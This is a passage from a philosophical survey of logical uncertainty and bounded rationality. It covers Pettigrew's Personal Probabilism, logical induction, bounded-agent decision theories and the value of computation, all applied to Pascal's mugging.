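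Next she draws up a truth table to check whether A and B can both be true. If it shows that they can't, she crosses out the first world and scales up the other three weights so that they add up to 1. They become 1/10, 6/10 and 3/10, which gives her new credences of 1/10 in A, 3/5 in B and 7/10 in "A or B". The last is now the sum of the other two, as the ordinary rules require for claims that exclude each other. Pettigrew proves that anyone who plans to revise her credences in a way that doesn't fit this pattern is open to a Dutch book, with some bets placed before she learns and some after. Logical discoveries and observations can therefore change credences in the same way, by removing worlds.

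Each of the standard rules still holds in a conditional form. Once the agent has learned that a sentence is a logical truth, she should be certain of it, and once she has learned that a sentence is a contradiction, she should give it credence 0. The rule for "or" applies once she has recognised which sentences are the "or" and the "and" of which others. Under the rule about entailment, she may not be more confident in A than in B once she has ruled out every world in which A is true and B is false.

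### Does the problem return one level up?

Sinan Dogramaci worried in 2018 that a rule so dependent on the individual might require nothing, since any proposition could be one that somebody has not ruled out being false. Pettigrew replies that each person should still be certain of some logical truths, even if there may be none of which everyone should be certain. He has taught logic many times and has often proved that (p → q) → (¬q → ¬p), where ¬ means "not". If some lapse left him with a credence of 0.5 in it, he would be breaking his own rule.

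A more serious charge is that the move to personal possibility only postpones the problem. Personal Probabilism requires an agent to be certain of anything that is true in all her personally possible worlds. If she could fail to notice that a claim has this status, as a student can fail to notice that a formula is a logical truth, the new rule would also ask too much of her. Pettigrew answers that a formula can be true in every logically possible world without anyone having thought about it, but a claim becomes true in all her personally possible worlds only when her own thinking and experience have ruled out the worlds where it is false. He says this cannot happen without her realising it.

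That seems right for worlds she removes in a single step, but people usually remove worlds over several steps. Suppose she reads on Monday that no trains run on public holidays, and learns on Tuesday that Friday is a public holiday. If Monday's reading removed every world with a train on a public holiday, and Tuesday's news removed every world in which Friday is an ordinary day, she has no worlds left with a train on Friday. But she may still turn up at the station. Similarly, in one of Pettigrew's own examples, learning that South Africa won the 2019 Rugby World Cup rules out all worlds in which England won it, provided one has already learned that only one team can win and that the two teams are different. This doesn't guarantee that the person has thought about England.

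Pettigrew can use Hacking's examiner to keep the problem from returning. We can say that on Monday the woman accepted the sentence "if it is a public holiday, there are no trains" without yet ruling out every world that conflicts with it. Her list still includes the impossible world in which this sentence is true, Friday is a holiday, and a train runs on Friday. She rules that world out only when she puts the two facts together. But then we cannot tell what the rule requires of someone until we know exactly which worlds she has ruled out. Pettigrew says little about when thinking rules out a world. He suggests one possible account, based on whether the mental process is reliable, but does not depend on it.

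### Two alternatives

Garber wanted to explain how a fact scientists already know can support a new theory. In 1915 Einstein defended his new theory of gravity by showing that it accounted for an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century. On the standard theory of credence, it is hard to see how this could have increased anyone's confidence in Einstein's theory, because astronomers were already certain of the oddity and could not learn it again. Garber answers that Einstein learned a logical fact, namely that his equations entailed the known result. A logically omniscient Einstein would have known this as soon as he wrote the equations down.

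To leave room for the discovery, Garber stops trying to describe one complete language for all of science. He compares his version of the theory to a hand-held calculator, into which a scientist enters only the sentences that matter for the problem she is working on. One of these may be "hypothesis *h* entails evidence *e*", which she enters as a single unit with no internal structure. The probability rules then allow her any credence in that sentence, because nothing in the calculator determines whether it is true or false.

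A small example shows how this helps. Let a scientist be certain of *e*, and spread her credence over four possibilities:

| | *h* entails *e* | *h* does not entail *e* |
|---|---|---|
| ***h* is true** | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| ***h* is false** | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Her credence in *h* starts at 0.4. If she proves that *h* entails *e*, only the left column remains, and her credence in *h* rises to 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 0.6. The old evidence has supported the new hypothesis, even though her confidence in the evidence never changed.

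A sentence with no structure could mean anything, so Garber adds a condition to make "entails" behave more like entailment. A person must give zero credence to *h* being true and entailing *e* while *e* is false. He proves that even with this condition, she can have credences strictly between 0 and 1 in every sentence of the form "*h* entails *e*", apart from a trivial exception.

Garber dislikes tying the Dutch book test to what a person knows about logic, as Hacking does, because he thinks it would leave too little of the mathematics of probability and bring the contested notion of knowledge into the theory. But his own approach requires more of people than Hacking's. The scientist must still be certain of every sentence that is true on all assignments of truth values to the units she has entered. A student who enters *p* and *q* must therefore be certain of Peirce's law at once, unless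 she enters the whole formula as another unit. Pettigrew borrows Garber's idea for cases like Einstein's, because crossing out the world where *h* is true and *e* is false achieves nothing if the scientist already gives it no credence. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that approaches like Garber's have serious internal difficulties and cannot solve the puzzle of old evidence. His argument concerns how to explain scientific confirmation, so someone could accept it and still think it rational to be unsure whether one claim entails another.

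Haim Gaifman (2004), in *Reasoning with limited resources and assigning probabilities to arithmetical statements*, also restricts the language. He treats a person as reasoning logically, at any one time, within a limited stock of sentences, and her credences need to fit together only there. The person betting on pi might have the ten sentences about the trillionth digit in her stock, but none of the steps in the long calculation that connects them with the definition of pi. She could then divide her credence among the ten sentences as she liked, as long as the total was 1. Pettigrew sees it as an advantage of his own account that he doesn't need to say which limited language somebody is reasoning in.

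### What the refuser gains

The weaker rule helps someone who has heard the mugger's offer but has not yet done the calculation. Suppose she has the same credence and values as Bostrom's Pascal. Until she multiplies, there are personally possible worlds in which the product is less than the one happy day her wallet is worth. The rule therefore allows her to be unsure whether paying has the higher expected utility, and the standard charge that her credences conflict fails. To blame her, a critic would have to argue that she should have done the calculation. Pettigrew points out that this depends on how much effort the reasoning would have taken and what she could expect to gain from it.

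Neither the weaker rule nor the original one determines what her credence in the mugger's story should be. The rule about entailment constrains it slightly. Anyone who receives a quadrillion happy days has received at least a trillion, so once she sees this, she cannot be more confident of getting at least a quadrillion than of getting at least a trillion. Her credence must not rise as the reward grows. But the probability rules allow it either to stay almost level, as Yudkowsky feared, or to fall fast enough to make every such offer a bad one, as the warier Pascal in Hiller and Hasan's dialogue wanted. She needs some other reason to choose between them.

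Once the mugger multiplies the figures aloud and she agrees with each step, she has worked out what they entail and can no longer plead ignorance of it. She has ruled out the worlds in which the product is less than one day. Personal Probabilism then requires her to be certain that, given her own credence and values, paying has an expected gain of 100 days in exchange for one.

Even now, refusing is not worse in *every* personally possible world, because she keeps her wallet if the mugger is a fraud. So the principle that Pettigrew uses against people who break his rule does not by itself rule out refusing. The requirement to pay comes from the further rule that she should maximise expected utility. The Dutch book argument already includes a version of this rule in its premise that someone with credence *p* should pay any price below *p* × *S*. If we measure the stakes in happy days and use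 the mugger's figures, she should pay anything up to 100 days.

She could accept the premise for ordinary stakes and reject it for astronomical ones. She could still keep the probability rules, because the Dutch books against people who break them work just as well with penny bets, and the accuracy argument doesn't involve bets at all. But then she would be refusing because she disagrees with expected utility theory about very long odds, and a logically omniscient person could disagree with it too. If she accepts the theory at those odds, along with her credence, her values and the arithmetic, she herself thinks she should hand over the wallet.

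## What can be demanded of an agent that must compute its beliefs?

Pettigrew's weaker rule puts few limits on what someone betting on the trillionth digit of pi may believe. She can sensibly assign a credence of 1/10 to each possible digit, but she can also be 99% confident, for no reason, that the digit is a 7, provided her credences in the other digits add up to 1%. Such confidence seems unreasonable even for someone who cannot compute the digit. Several theorists have therefore looked for a standard that an agent with limited computing power can meet but that still rules out wild guesses.

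### Degrees of incoherence

Credences are coherent if they obey the rules of probability, which protects the agent from a Dutch book. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, accept that uncertainty about mathematics is incoherent and ask how incoherent it is. Someone who rounds coherent credences to two decimal places may end up with credences that no longer add up to 1, and so may someone who rounds them to ten places, but it would be odd to call the two equally irrational.

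Their measure divides the amount a bookmaker can be sure of winning by the amount at risk. Suppose exactly one of three horses will win a race, and a woman's credences in the three are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. She will pay 60p, 70p and 20p for bets that each return £1 if the horse wins. A bookmaker who sells her all three takes £1.50 and pays out £1, so she is sure to lose 50p. The most she could lose on each bet adds up to £1.50, so her rate of incoherence is 0.50 ÷ 1.50, or 1/3. Someone with a credence of 0.12 in each of the ten possible digits has a rate of 1/6, and someone with a credence of 0.101 in each has a rate of about 1%.

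The version used for mathematical claims divides by the size of the stake. For a single claim, this rate is the gap between the credence and the claim's truth value. The sixth decimal digit of pi is 2, so a credence of 1/10 in that claim has a rate of 0.9. Someone who doesn't know the digit can't work out this rate, but she can reduce it by computing.

Seidenfeld and colleagues give the example of a square inside a circle, with its corners on the circle. A point chosen at random inside the circle has a probability of 2/π, or about 0.6366, of falling in the square. Someone who remembers only a few digits of pi could treat this number as unknown and spread her credence evenly between 0 and 1. This is incoherent, because 2/π can have only one value. She then has a computer pick random points and revises her credences in the usual way as the results come in. After 10¹⁶ points, she is more than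 99.9% confident that the number lies between 0.63661971 and 0.63661990, which would make the sixth decimal digit of pi a 2. Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that, under modest conditions, the incoherence of someone who learns this way almost surely shrinks to zero.

The rate of incoherence is little help with the mugger, because a nearly coherent credence can still lead to a drastic choice. Suppose a long proof would show that the mugger's promise is impossible, so the only coherent credence in it is 0. Pascal's credence of 10⁻¹⁶ would then have a rate of incoherence of just 10⁻¹⁶, but by his own calculation he should still pay.

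### Beliefs as market prices

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) keeps the Dutch book test but limits the bookmaker, who has to compute his bets too. The reasoner fails only if the bookmaker can win an unlimited amount from her.

"Logical Induction" treats a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. Each sentence in a logical language has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If she prices a share in "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7" at 10 cents, her credence in that sentence is 0.1, and she must buy or sell at that price. She revises her prices every day, while a slow process of deduction, such as a community of mathematicians publishing checked proofs, adds to the list of proven sentences.

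A trader is a strategy for betting against her. Each day it uses the price history to decide which shares to buy and sell. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to work out the day's orders grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days so far. Each day, we value its shares under every assignment of truth and falsehood that fits what the mathematicians have proved by then. The trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within some limit but its possible gains do not. Garrabrant and colleagues use the term "logical inductor" for a market that no efficient trader can exploit.

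Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader has risked about $50 and gains 50 cents a day from then on. A reasoner who corrects her price soon after the proof loses only a limited amount to this trader, so she can still meet the criterion. She can't let a price swing between 40 and 60 cents forever either, because a trader could keep buying low and selling high. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every price settles to a limit, and that these limits obey all the rules of probability. A logical inductor therefore approaches logical omniscience but never reaches it.

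*Logical Induction* also proves that a computer program can meet the criterion. A commenter on *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan 2016), a blog post about the theory, explains how. The program combines all the efficient traders into one super-trader, which can exploit any market that any of them could exploit. It then looks for prices at which the super-trader would not buy or sell anything. Such prices exist because a trader's orders must change smoothly as prices change. If a trader buys a share at 40 cents and sells it at 60, there is a price in between at which it does neither.

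The criterion gives the sensible answer about remote digits of pi, at least in the long run. Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing "the *n*th digit is a 7" at 15 cents. If a tenth of the digits are 7s, a trader who sells one share in each sentence collects 15 cents and pays out 10 on average, so the trader's profit grows without limit at an average of 5 cents per digit. To prevent this, the reasoner's prices for remote digits must approach 10 cents, which they can do long before anyone computes those digits. The result assumes that no efficient method can predict the digits better than chance. That seems true, but Yuan points out that nobody has proved even that the ten digits occur equally often.

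A reasoner who meets the criterion can't be 99% confident that each remote digit is a 7. But she can be that confident about the trillionth digit alone, because a trader can make only a limited profit from a single mistake. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that they have only poor bounds on how long good behaviour takes to appear, and they call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task.

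We can run the same test on claims that aren't mathematical, such as the mugger's promise, if someone announces whether each mugger has kept his word. Suppose muggers make the same offer every day and none ever delivers. If the price of "today's mugger will deliver" stayed at 10 cents, a trader could sell a share every day and make unlimited profits, so the price has to fall towards zero.

But it can fall slowly. Suppose the price for the *n*th mugger is 1/*n*² dollars. A trader who sells one share each day will collect less than $1.65 in total, however many muggers appear. The trader could earn more by selling ever more shares, but only by taking ever larger risks, so these prices don't give the trader unlimited profits for a limited risk. After a thousand broken promises, the reasoner's credence in the next one is still about one in a million, and an offer of 10¹⁸ happy days is worth about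 10¹² days to her. She must meet a billion muggers before her credence falls to 10⁻¹⁸, where the offer is worth no more than the wallet.

### Promises and their records

Logical induction is a theory of belief and doesn't cover choice. Oesterheld and colleagues offer a theory of choice for an agent who faces a series of decisions. In each round, she picks an option, estimates the reward she will get, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. She aims for the best reward in the current round, regardless of the effect on later ones.

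She also considers a set of hypotheses, which might include everything that a program can compute within some time limit. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent rejects it in that round if its promise is higher than her own estimate. A hypothesis that promises more may have found a better option, so she needs a reason to keep rejecting it. The theory counts her as rational if she meets two conditions:

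- In the long run, her estimates are on average no higher than the rewards she receives.
- If she rejects a hypothesis infinitely often, she must also test it by taking the option it recommends. Over those tests, its record, which is the total of the rewards minus the promises, must fall without limit.

The record can fall by at most 1 in each test, so the second condition requires infinitely many tests.

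To see how the conditions work together, suppose that in each round the agent can either take a known sum or bet on a remote binary digit of pi, which pays 1 or 0. One hypothesis always recommends the known sum and promises that amount. Its record never falls, so she can reject it only finitely often, and her estimates must eventually be at least as high as the known sum. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If she cannot predict the digits, this bet pays 0.5 on average, so the hypothesis's record improves with testing and she must eventually stop rejecting it too. The same is true for any fixed promise below 0.5. In the long run, her estimates must therefore be at least as high as the larger of 0.5 and the known sum. By the first condition, she must earn that much on average. She can do so only if she bets on the digit when the known sum is below 0.5 and takes the known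 sum when it is above 0.5, in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. Every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its savings if they are smaller. The highest bid becomes the agent's estimate, and she follows the winner's recommendation. The winner pays its bid from its savings and collects the reward. Every hypothesis also receives an allowance that shrinks over time but whose total grows without limit, so even one that has failed many times can eventually afford another test. The agent needs more computing time than the hypotheses she tests, by a factor that can grow as slowly as we like.

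To apply this auction to Pascal's mugging, suppose that keeping the wallet is worth 0.5 and that one hypothesis always recommends paying and predicts a reward of 1, but the mugger never delivers. Each time the agent tests the hypothesis by paying, the hypothesis loses about 0.5 of its savings. If its allowance in round *n* is 1/*n*, it can win again only after the round number has grown by about 65%. A test in round 1,000 would be followed by another around round 1,650 and a third around round 2,720. The share of rounds in which the agent pays therefore falls to zero, but she never stops altogether, because the theory requires her to test the hypothesis again as long as it predicts more than she expects to get by refusing.

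### Lotteries with very large prizes

The theory also supports expected value in repeated gambles. Suppose each round includes a lottery that the agent can identify, whose expected reward she can efficiently compute, and whose outcomes are independent across rounds. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that her long-run average reward will almost surely be at least the lotteries' average expected reward. They prove a similar result for gambles that only look random to her, such as bets on remote digits of pi.

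This result could favour the mugger. Suppose one mugger in 10¹⁶ is genuine and provides 10¹⁸ happy days. We can fit the offer into the theory by giving that prize a value of 1 and the wallet 10⁻¹⁸. Paying then has an expected reward of 10⁻¹⁶, and the agent must eventually learn to pay. But even if she met one mugger every second, she would wait about 300 million years on average for the first genuine one.

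The rescaling works only if there is a largest possible reward, and Bostrom's Pascal has none because he puts no upper limit on the value of happy days. The proof also depends on this limit. When the agent rejects a hypothesis, the hypothesis's savings are smaller than its promise, which is at most 1. Since its allowance keeps adding up, it must have lost almost all of that money on failed tests. Without a limit on promises, the agent could reject a hypothesis with large savings and a good record because its latest promise was larger than its savings.

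Even if rewards are bounded, the theory doesn't determine whether someone who meets a mugger once should pay. Her choice in the first round has no effect on her average over infinitely many rounds, so she can satisfy the theory either way. Oesterheld and colleagues say that they can't tell anyone what odds to accept on an unproven conjecture, and that no theory could. They require an agent to learn to bet sensibly on remote digits of pi, but not to do so from the start.

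Another approach is to judge the program that makes an agent's decisions rather than each decision. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* uses a standard called bounded optimality, which an agent meets if its program is the best one its hardware can run. This standard doesn't require any calculation that the hardware can't do. But the designer still has to rank the programs. If she ranks them by expected utility, using Pascal's credences and his unlimited scale of value, a program that pays the mugger will rank above an otherwise similar one that refuses.

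### Only what a computer could do

These theories depend on choices about how much computing time an agent or its rivals have. In *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, Lopez-Wild tries to avoid such choices. He begins with a dispute between Jennifer Carr and David Thorstad. Carr (2022) argues that theories of limited rationality have no principled way to decide which limits count as excuses. They usually excuse people for having small memories but not for being biased, and she thinks only convention separates the two. Thorstad (2024) replies that we can excuse limits set by a person's fixed mental architecture, such as working memory capacity. But then what is rational still varies with each person's abilities.

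The only limit Lopez-Wild recognises is that an agent can do no more than a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited time and memory. He argues that a rule no Turing machine could satisfy cannot bind any real agent, because nobody can be obliged to do the impossible. His main result concerns credences in infinitely many mutually exclusive claims. Some theories allow a person to give zero credence to each ticket winning an infinite lottery while being certain that one of them will win. Lopez-Wild proves that, in a wide class of cases, computable credences cannot behave like this, and the credence that one of the tickets will win must equal the sum of the credences that each will win.

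On this standard, Bostrom's Pascal has no excuse, since any computer can do his multiplication. Someone who meets Yudkowsky's mugger has a better excuse, because no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction in full. She therefore has no duty to give the mugger's story exactly the credence that Solomonoff induction would. But computable methods can come close. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, in the limit, a logical inductor gives any sequence of observations at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff induction gives it. Multiplying the probability by an ordinary fixed fraction makes no practical difference when the reward is 3^^^^3 lives.

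### Calculations that would take too long

A calculation that a Turing machine could finish might still take longer than the age of the universe. In *Against the Possibility of a Formal Account of Rationality*, Lingamneni (2013) therefore proposes the stricter test that a decision rule can bind rational agents only if a computer can follow it in polynomial time. This means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

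Many simple questions probably fail this test. We could find out whether a formula with 100 basic sentences can be true by checking every combination of truth and falsehood, but there are about 10³⁰ combinations, so a computer that checked a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years. Cleverer methods solve many such problems quickly, but most computer scientists believe that no method is fast for all of them. The philosopher Isaac Levi held that people still have a duty to get as close as they can to ideal rationality, with the help of education, therapy and machines. Lingamneni answers that no amount of help would bring them close for the hardest problems. He is also not satisfied with methods that work on typical cases, because someone who wanted to exploit us could choose the cases on which they fail.

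Critics of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is among our most important moral tasks, can use a similar argument. Suppose a woman wonders whether to give a tiny positive credence to some remote catastrophe. Either a positive credence or zero might contradict her other beliefs, but checking could take too long for any computer. A logical inductor can have either credence for now, since only contradictions that an efficient trader can exploit count against it. So she seems to have no duty to choose the positive credence and spend her money on preventing the catastrophe. If caution required a positive credence whenever she couldn't settle the question, she would have to keep spending more on increasingly unlikely disasters.

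One reply is that giving a claim zero credence is dangerous, because someone who does so should bet against it at any odds and could lose a great deal if she later changed her mind. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that, if a sentence can be neither proved nor refuted, a logical inductor's credence in it does not shrink to zero. But this result concerns the limit and sets no minimum on her credence today.

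Computational complexity is also probably not what troubles the critic. Someone who could check all her beliefs for consistency in a second might still refuse to act on tiny probabilities of enormous harm. The critic can reply that the two worries make each other worse, because an agent has less reason to spend money on the basis of a tiny credence if it might contradict her other beliefs. But complexity theory describes how the work grows as problems get larger, and it does not show that any single calculation is too hard. It therefore excuses nobody from the mugger's short multiplication, though it might still apply to the harder step of arriving at a credence in his story.

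## When is it rational to leave a calculation undone?

Almost anyone could do the mugger's multiplication, but people sensibly skip many calculations they could do. Few shoppers work out the shortest route round a supermarket, because saving a minute isn't worth the effort. Someone who refuses the mugger could say that calculating the value of his offer isn't worth the effort either. Whether she is right depends on how much she could expect to gain by thinking it through, and decision theory offers a way to estimate this in advance.

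### The value of free information

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that, under certain assumptions, free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision. Pettigrew explains the theorem with a person who has to make a choice on Wednesday. On Tuesday she can get the answer to some question and revise her credences in the usual way, and on Wednesday she picks whichever option looks best. On Monday she should expect to do at least as well with the answer as without it, and better if she thinks it might change her choice.

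Take the woman with a credence of 0.4 in rain, whose colleague offers her £30 if it rains in exchange for £10 now. Without further information she takes the bet, which is worth £12 to her. Now suppose she can first look at a perfectly reliable forecast. If it predicts rain, she will take the bet and end up with £30, and if it predicts a dry day, she will keep her £10. Before she looks, she expects

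0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 10 = 18

so the forecast is worth £6 to her. A vaguer forecast might be worth nothing. If it would leave her with a credence of either 0.5 or 0.35, she would take the bet in both cases, because the bet is a good one at any credence above a third.

In general, the value of information is the difference between two quantities:

(the best expected utility she could get after each possible answer, averaged over the answers) − (the best expected utility she could get with no answer)

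The difference can't be negative, because she can ignore the answer and act as she would have without it. Whatever the answer, her new best option is at least as good, by her revised credences, as her original choice. The result is older than Good's article. Ramsey's *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), a note published sixty years after his death, contains a proof that free knowledge is worth having in expectation, and Pettigrew thinks Savage knew of the result by 1954.

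In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" as it stands and examines what the proof assumes. One assumption is that finding out does not itself change what the options lead to. A mugger who rewarded only people who paid without doing the sum would violate it, because anyone who did the sum, however quick it was, would lose the reward. The theorem also assumes precise credences. *Can free evidence be bad?* argues that it does not extend to people with imprecise credences, such as someone who can say only that her credence in rain is between 0.2 and 0.6. The existing decision theories for such people can make it rational to avoid free evidence. This exception could matter for the mugger, since few people have a precise credence in his story.

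### When thinking has a price

In Pettigrew's theory, a proof rules out personally possible worlds just as an observation does, so he can apply Good's theorem to logic. But reasoning always takes a person at least a little time or effort, so he weighs this against the expected gain. If the expected gain is greater, she ought to do the reasoning, and we can criticise her if she doesn't.

This condition answers the worry that the weaker rule for credences excuses people from any logic they can't be bothered to do. Pettigrew thinks it matches our ordinary judgments. Almost anyone can see at once that if neither A nor B is true, then A is not true, so a logically competent person has no excuse for being unsure of it. Other cases depend on the person. A student who has just learned truth tables may be excused for doubting de Morgan's laws (which relate "and", "or" and "not"), while Pettigrew may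 not, because deriving them would take the student much more effort.

In Hacking's example, someone has to choose among three guesses, each worth 80 cents to her, as it would be if she had one chance in three of winning $2.40. Calculating the answer guarantees her the $2.40, but each step costs 25 cents. Since a sure answer is worth $1.60 more than a guess, she should calculate if it takes six steps, which cost $1.50, but guess if it takes seven, which cost $1.75.

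The same reasoning answers Savage's complaint about the remote digit of pi. Suppose an agent will win £10 for naming the digit correctly, and she gives each possible digit a credence of 1/10. A guess is worth £1 and a sure answer is worth £10, so she should compute the digit if doing so costs less than £9. If it would take a week of hired computer time, which costs more than that, it is rational for her to guess.

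To estimate the gain from reasoning, an agent needs some view about what the reasoning might show. Often she has credences in a few claims but none about how a particular calculation will come out, so many different weightings of the worlds she has not ruled out fit her credences. Pettigrew says that she must do the reasoning only if, on all of these weightings, the expected gain outweighs the time and effort it takes. Someone with no opinion about the result may therefore escape the obligation, because one of the permitted weightings could give no weight to any result that would change her choice. This seems too lenient, because an engineer who had formed no opinion about whether a calculation would show a bridge to be unsafe would have no duty to do it.

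### Deciding whether to think

Savage asked whether decision theory could allow for the effort of thinking or whether this would lead to paradox. The difficulty is a regress. The person in Hacking's example has to decide whether a sure answer is worth the steps needed to reach it, and this is a small calculation of its own. Perhaps she should first work out whether that calculation is worth doing, but this also takes thought. Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, points out that in daily life we do stop somewhere, and asks what would make it rational to stop.

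One possible answer is that the cost condition is a standard for judging what people do, and they don't need to think it through themselves. Someone who guesses at seven steps out of habit meets it without comparing anything. But then we would sometimes have to blame a person for skipping a calculation that she couldn't have known was worth doing, and Hacking and Pettigrew wanted to avoid that kind of demand.

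We can soften the demand for an endless series of comparisons by using Hacking's strict sense of "know" and judging a person by the comparisons she has actually made. The danger is that someone who never asks whether to think would never be at fault.

The regress is also a less serious problem at small stakes than it looks. The person in Hacking's example can gain at most $1.60 by deliberating, so she has no reason to put more than $1.60 worth of effort into thinking, including thinking about whether to think. If the calculation looks long at a glance, she can guess.

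Economists often assume that people choose imperfectly because thinking is costly, but that they choose the best way of thinking given its cost. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, asks whether we can describe such a person consistently. If choosing an action is hard, choosing a way of thinking should be hard too. In his example, an agent can take either $100 or a bet that pays $200 if a particular 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. The agent has enough information to determine the answer but doesn't know it, so Lipman treats it as random from the agent's point of view. The agent can try to compute the answer, but he may not know how hard the computation is or whether his calculator can manage it. He could buy a book of algorithms to find out. Each new option brings new uncertainty, which he can try to reduce in further ways.

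Lipman looks for a point at which this process stops adding anything. Write U(O) for the uncertainty that goes with a set of options O, and D(U(O)) for all the options the agent has once we include every way of resolving that uncertainty. The regress ends if there is a set for which

O = D(U(O))

Mathematicians call this a fixed point. Starting with the simple actions and adding one level after another is not enough in general to reach one, even with an infinite sequence of levels. At each level the agent can investigate only the levels below it, so a plan that asks a question about the first level, then one about the second, and so on without end, does not appear at any of them. Lipman therefore continues the construction past the end of the infinite sequence, using the numbers that set theorists use to count beyond infinity. He proves that the process always reaches a fixed point eventually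 if we limit how much a single computation can reveal.

These levels are part of the economist's work in building the model, and the agent doesn't have to think through any of them. Lipman argues that once the model contains all the agent's options, including every way of thinking about them, we have to assume the agent picks the one that seems best to him, since nothing else would explain his choice.

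The proof gives no method for finding the fixed point, and it takes the agent's first impressions of his options as given, though these may be badly mistaken. We can therefore consistently describe a woman who walks away from the mugger as choosing what seems best to her from all her options, including every way she could think further. But this description would be just as consistent if her impression that the calculation wasn't worth doing were absurd.

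The computer scientists Russell and Wefald describe a method that a machine could use in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*. In a board game such as Othello, a program looks ahead at possible moves and replies, and each extra position it examines takes time. Their method estimates the value of examining one more position as if the program would move immediately afterwards. The program takes the step with the highest estimated value and stops when no step seems worth the time it takes. According to the notes on their 1991 book at CogSci Summaries, a program that works this way computes only when it helps.

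Treating each step of a calculation as the last can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose that in Hacking's example the calculation takes either two steps or fourteen, with equal probability. The first step never produces an answer, so if we value it as the last step, it just loses 25 cents. By this rule, the person should guess at once for 80 cents. But she would do better to try two steps and guess only if she hasn't finished. She would then end up with $1.90 half the time and 30 cents the other half, an average of $1.10. Russell and Wefald also show that their assumption does not hold in general. Even so, their Othello program soundly beat a standard search program that evaluated positions the same way, while examining far fewer of them. A rough estimate of the value of thinking can be good enough to act on, and the program didn't need to estimate the value of making that estimate.

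### What thinking about the mugger is worth

Neither Hacking nor Pettigrew applies the cost condition to Pascal's mugging, so the figures that follow are only an illustration, with invented credences.

Before the mugger speaks, a woman who has never imagined such an offer has not considered that the man ahead of her might control another dimension. That possibility therefore adds nothing to her estimate of what she might gain by thinking harder. She does nothing wrong by thinking about dinner on the walk home, because she could consider countless strange possibilities instead and nothing she believes favours this one.

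This excuse has a limit, because someone with an unlimited scale of value can have a reason to look for enormous stakes before anyone mentions them. Suppose she thinks a day of reflection has a one-in-a-billion chance of uncovering an opportunity worth a trillion happy days. The reflection then has an expected value of 1,000 happy days, so she may have a reason to undertake it, even though she is blameless for not thinking about the mugger in particular.

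Now suppose the mugger offers her 10¹⁸ happy days for a wallet worth one. She hasn't done the sum, so, following Lipman, we can treat its result as random from her point of view. She thinks there is a 1% chance that it will favour paying by 99 days, as it did for Bostrom's Pascal. Otherwise, she expects to find that the promise is worth nothing, and she will keep her wallet. Compared with refusing at once, doing the sum gains her 0.01 × 99, or 0.99 days, on average. If the sum uses up ten seconds of happy life, she should do it unless she thinks the chance of its favouring payment is below about one in 850,000.

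If the mugger makes the promise a thousand times larger and her other figures stay the same, doing the sum is worth about 1,000 days more than refusing at once:

| What she does | Promise of 10¹⁸ days | Promise of 10²¹ days |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses without doing the sum | 1 | 1 |
| Pays without doing the sum | 1 | 1,000 |
| Does the sum, then decides | 1.99 | 1,000.99 |

The middle row makes things worse for her. Good's theorem compares thinking with the *best* she could do without thinking. At the smaller promise, paying and refusing are equally good for someone who won't do the sum. At the larger one, paying is far better, and doing the sum improves on it by only 0.99 days, because it can only save her the wallet in the 99% of cases where the promise is worthless. So by the theorem's measure, thinking about the mugger is never worth more than the one day she would lose by paying him. If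 thinking would lose her more than a day, she would be right not to think, but at the larger promise she should then hand over the wallet.

The time it takes to think therefore can't justify ignoring the mugger for long if her scale of value has no upper limit. However small she thinks the chance that the calculation would favour paying, he can name a promise large enough to make ten seconds of calculation worthwhile, unless her estimate of that chance falls as the promise grows. An upper limit would protect her. If no outcome could be worth more to her than 10¹⁶ happy days, a promise to which she gave a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ would never be worth more than her wallet. Once she knew this, she would gain nothing by calculating the value of larger promises.

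The mugger also reduces the effort of calculating by doing the sum aloud. Lipman remarks that the form of a problem can change what people do when they don't see everything that follows from what they know. He imagines someone choosing from 45,000 strategies listed in rows. She will probably notice if the first strategy is always worse than the second, but she is less likely to notice if the better one is in row 20,000. Bostrom's mugger makes the result of the sum as hard to miss as a better strategy in the next row.

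Reaching a credence could take much longer than multiplying it. She might want to question the mugger, read some physics or sleep on it. If this took more than a day of happy life, she would lose more than she could gain compared with immediately choosing the better of paying and refusing. The cost condition then allows her to stop investigating, but she still has to use the credence she has to choose between paying and refusing.

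### Refusing to listen

A person might adopt a standing rule against such offers to avoid judging each one. This makes sense for ordinary frauds. Suppose a woman receives hundreds of emails that each promise her £10,000, and she thinks one in a million is genuine. Reading one carefully has an expected gain of a penny and takes a minute, which she values at 20p, so she should delete them all unread.

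But the case for the rule depends on the size of the prize. If she had the credence and values of Bostrom's Pascal, she would give up an expected 99 days for every ten seconds the rule saved her. An exception for enormous promises would be quick to apply and would keep nearly all the rule's benefit. A fixed time budget for strange ideas, which a commenter under Yudkowsky's post suggested, doesn't help much either, because the calculation would fit into almost any budget.

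Someone might defend the rule as a deterrent, because people who pay muggers will attract more of them. This is a good reason for anyone who thinks that muggers are frauds. It has little appeal for a person who accepts Pascal's figures, because she expects a net gain of 99 days from each visit and should welcome more muggers as long as she has wallets to give them.

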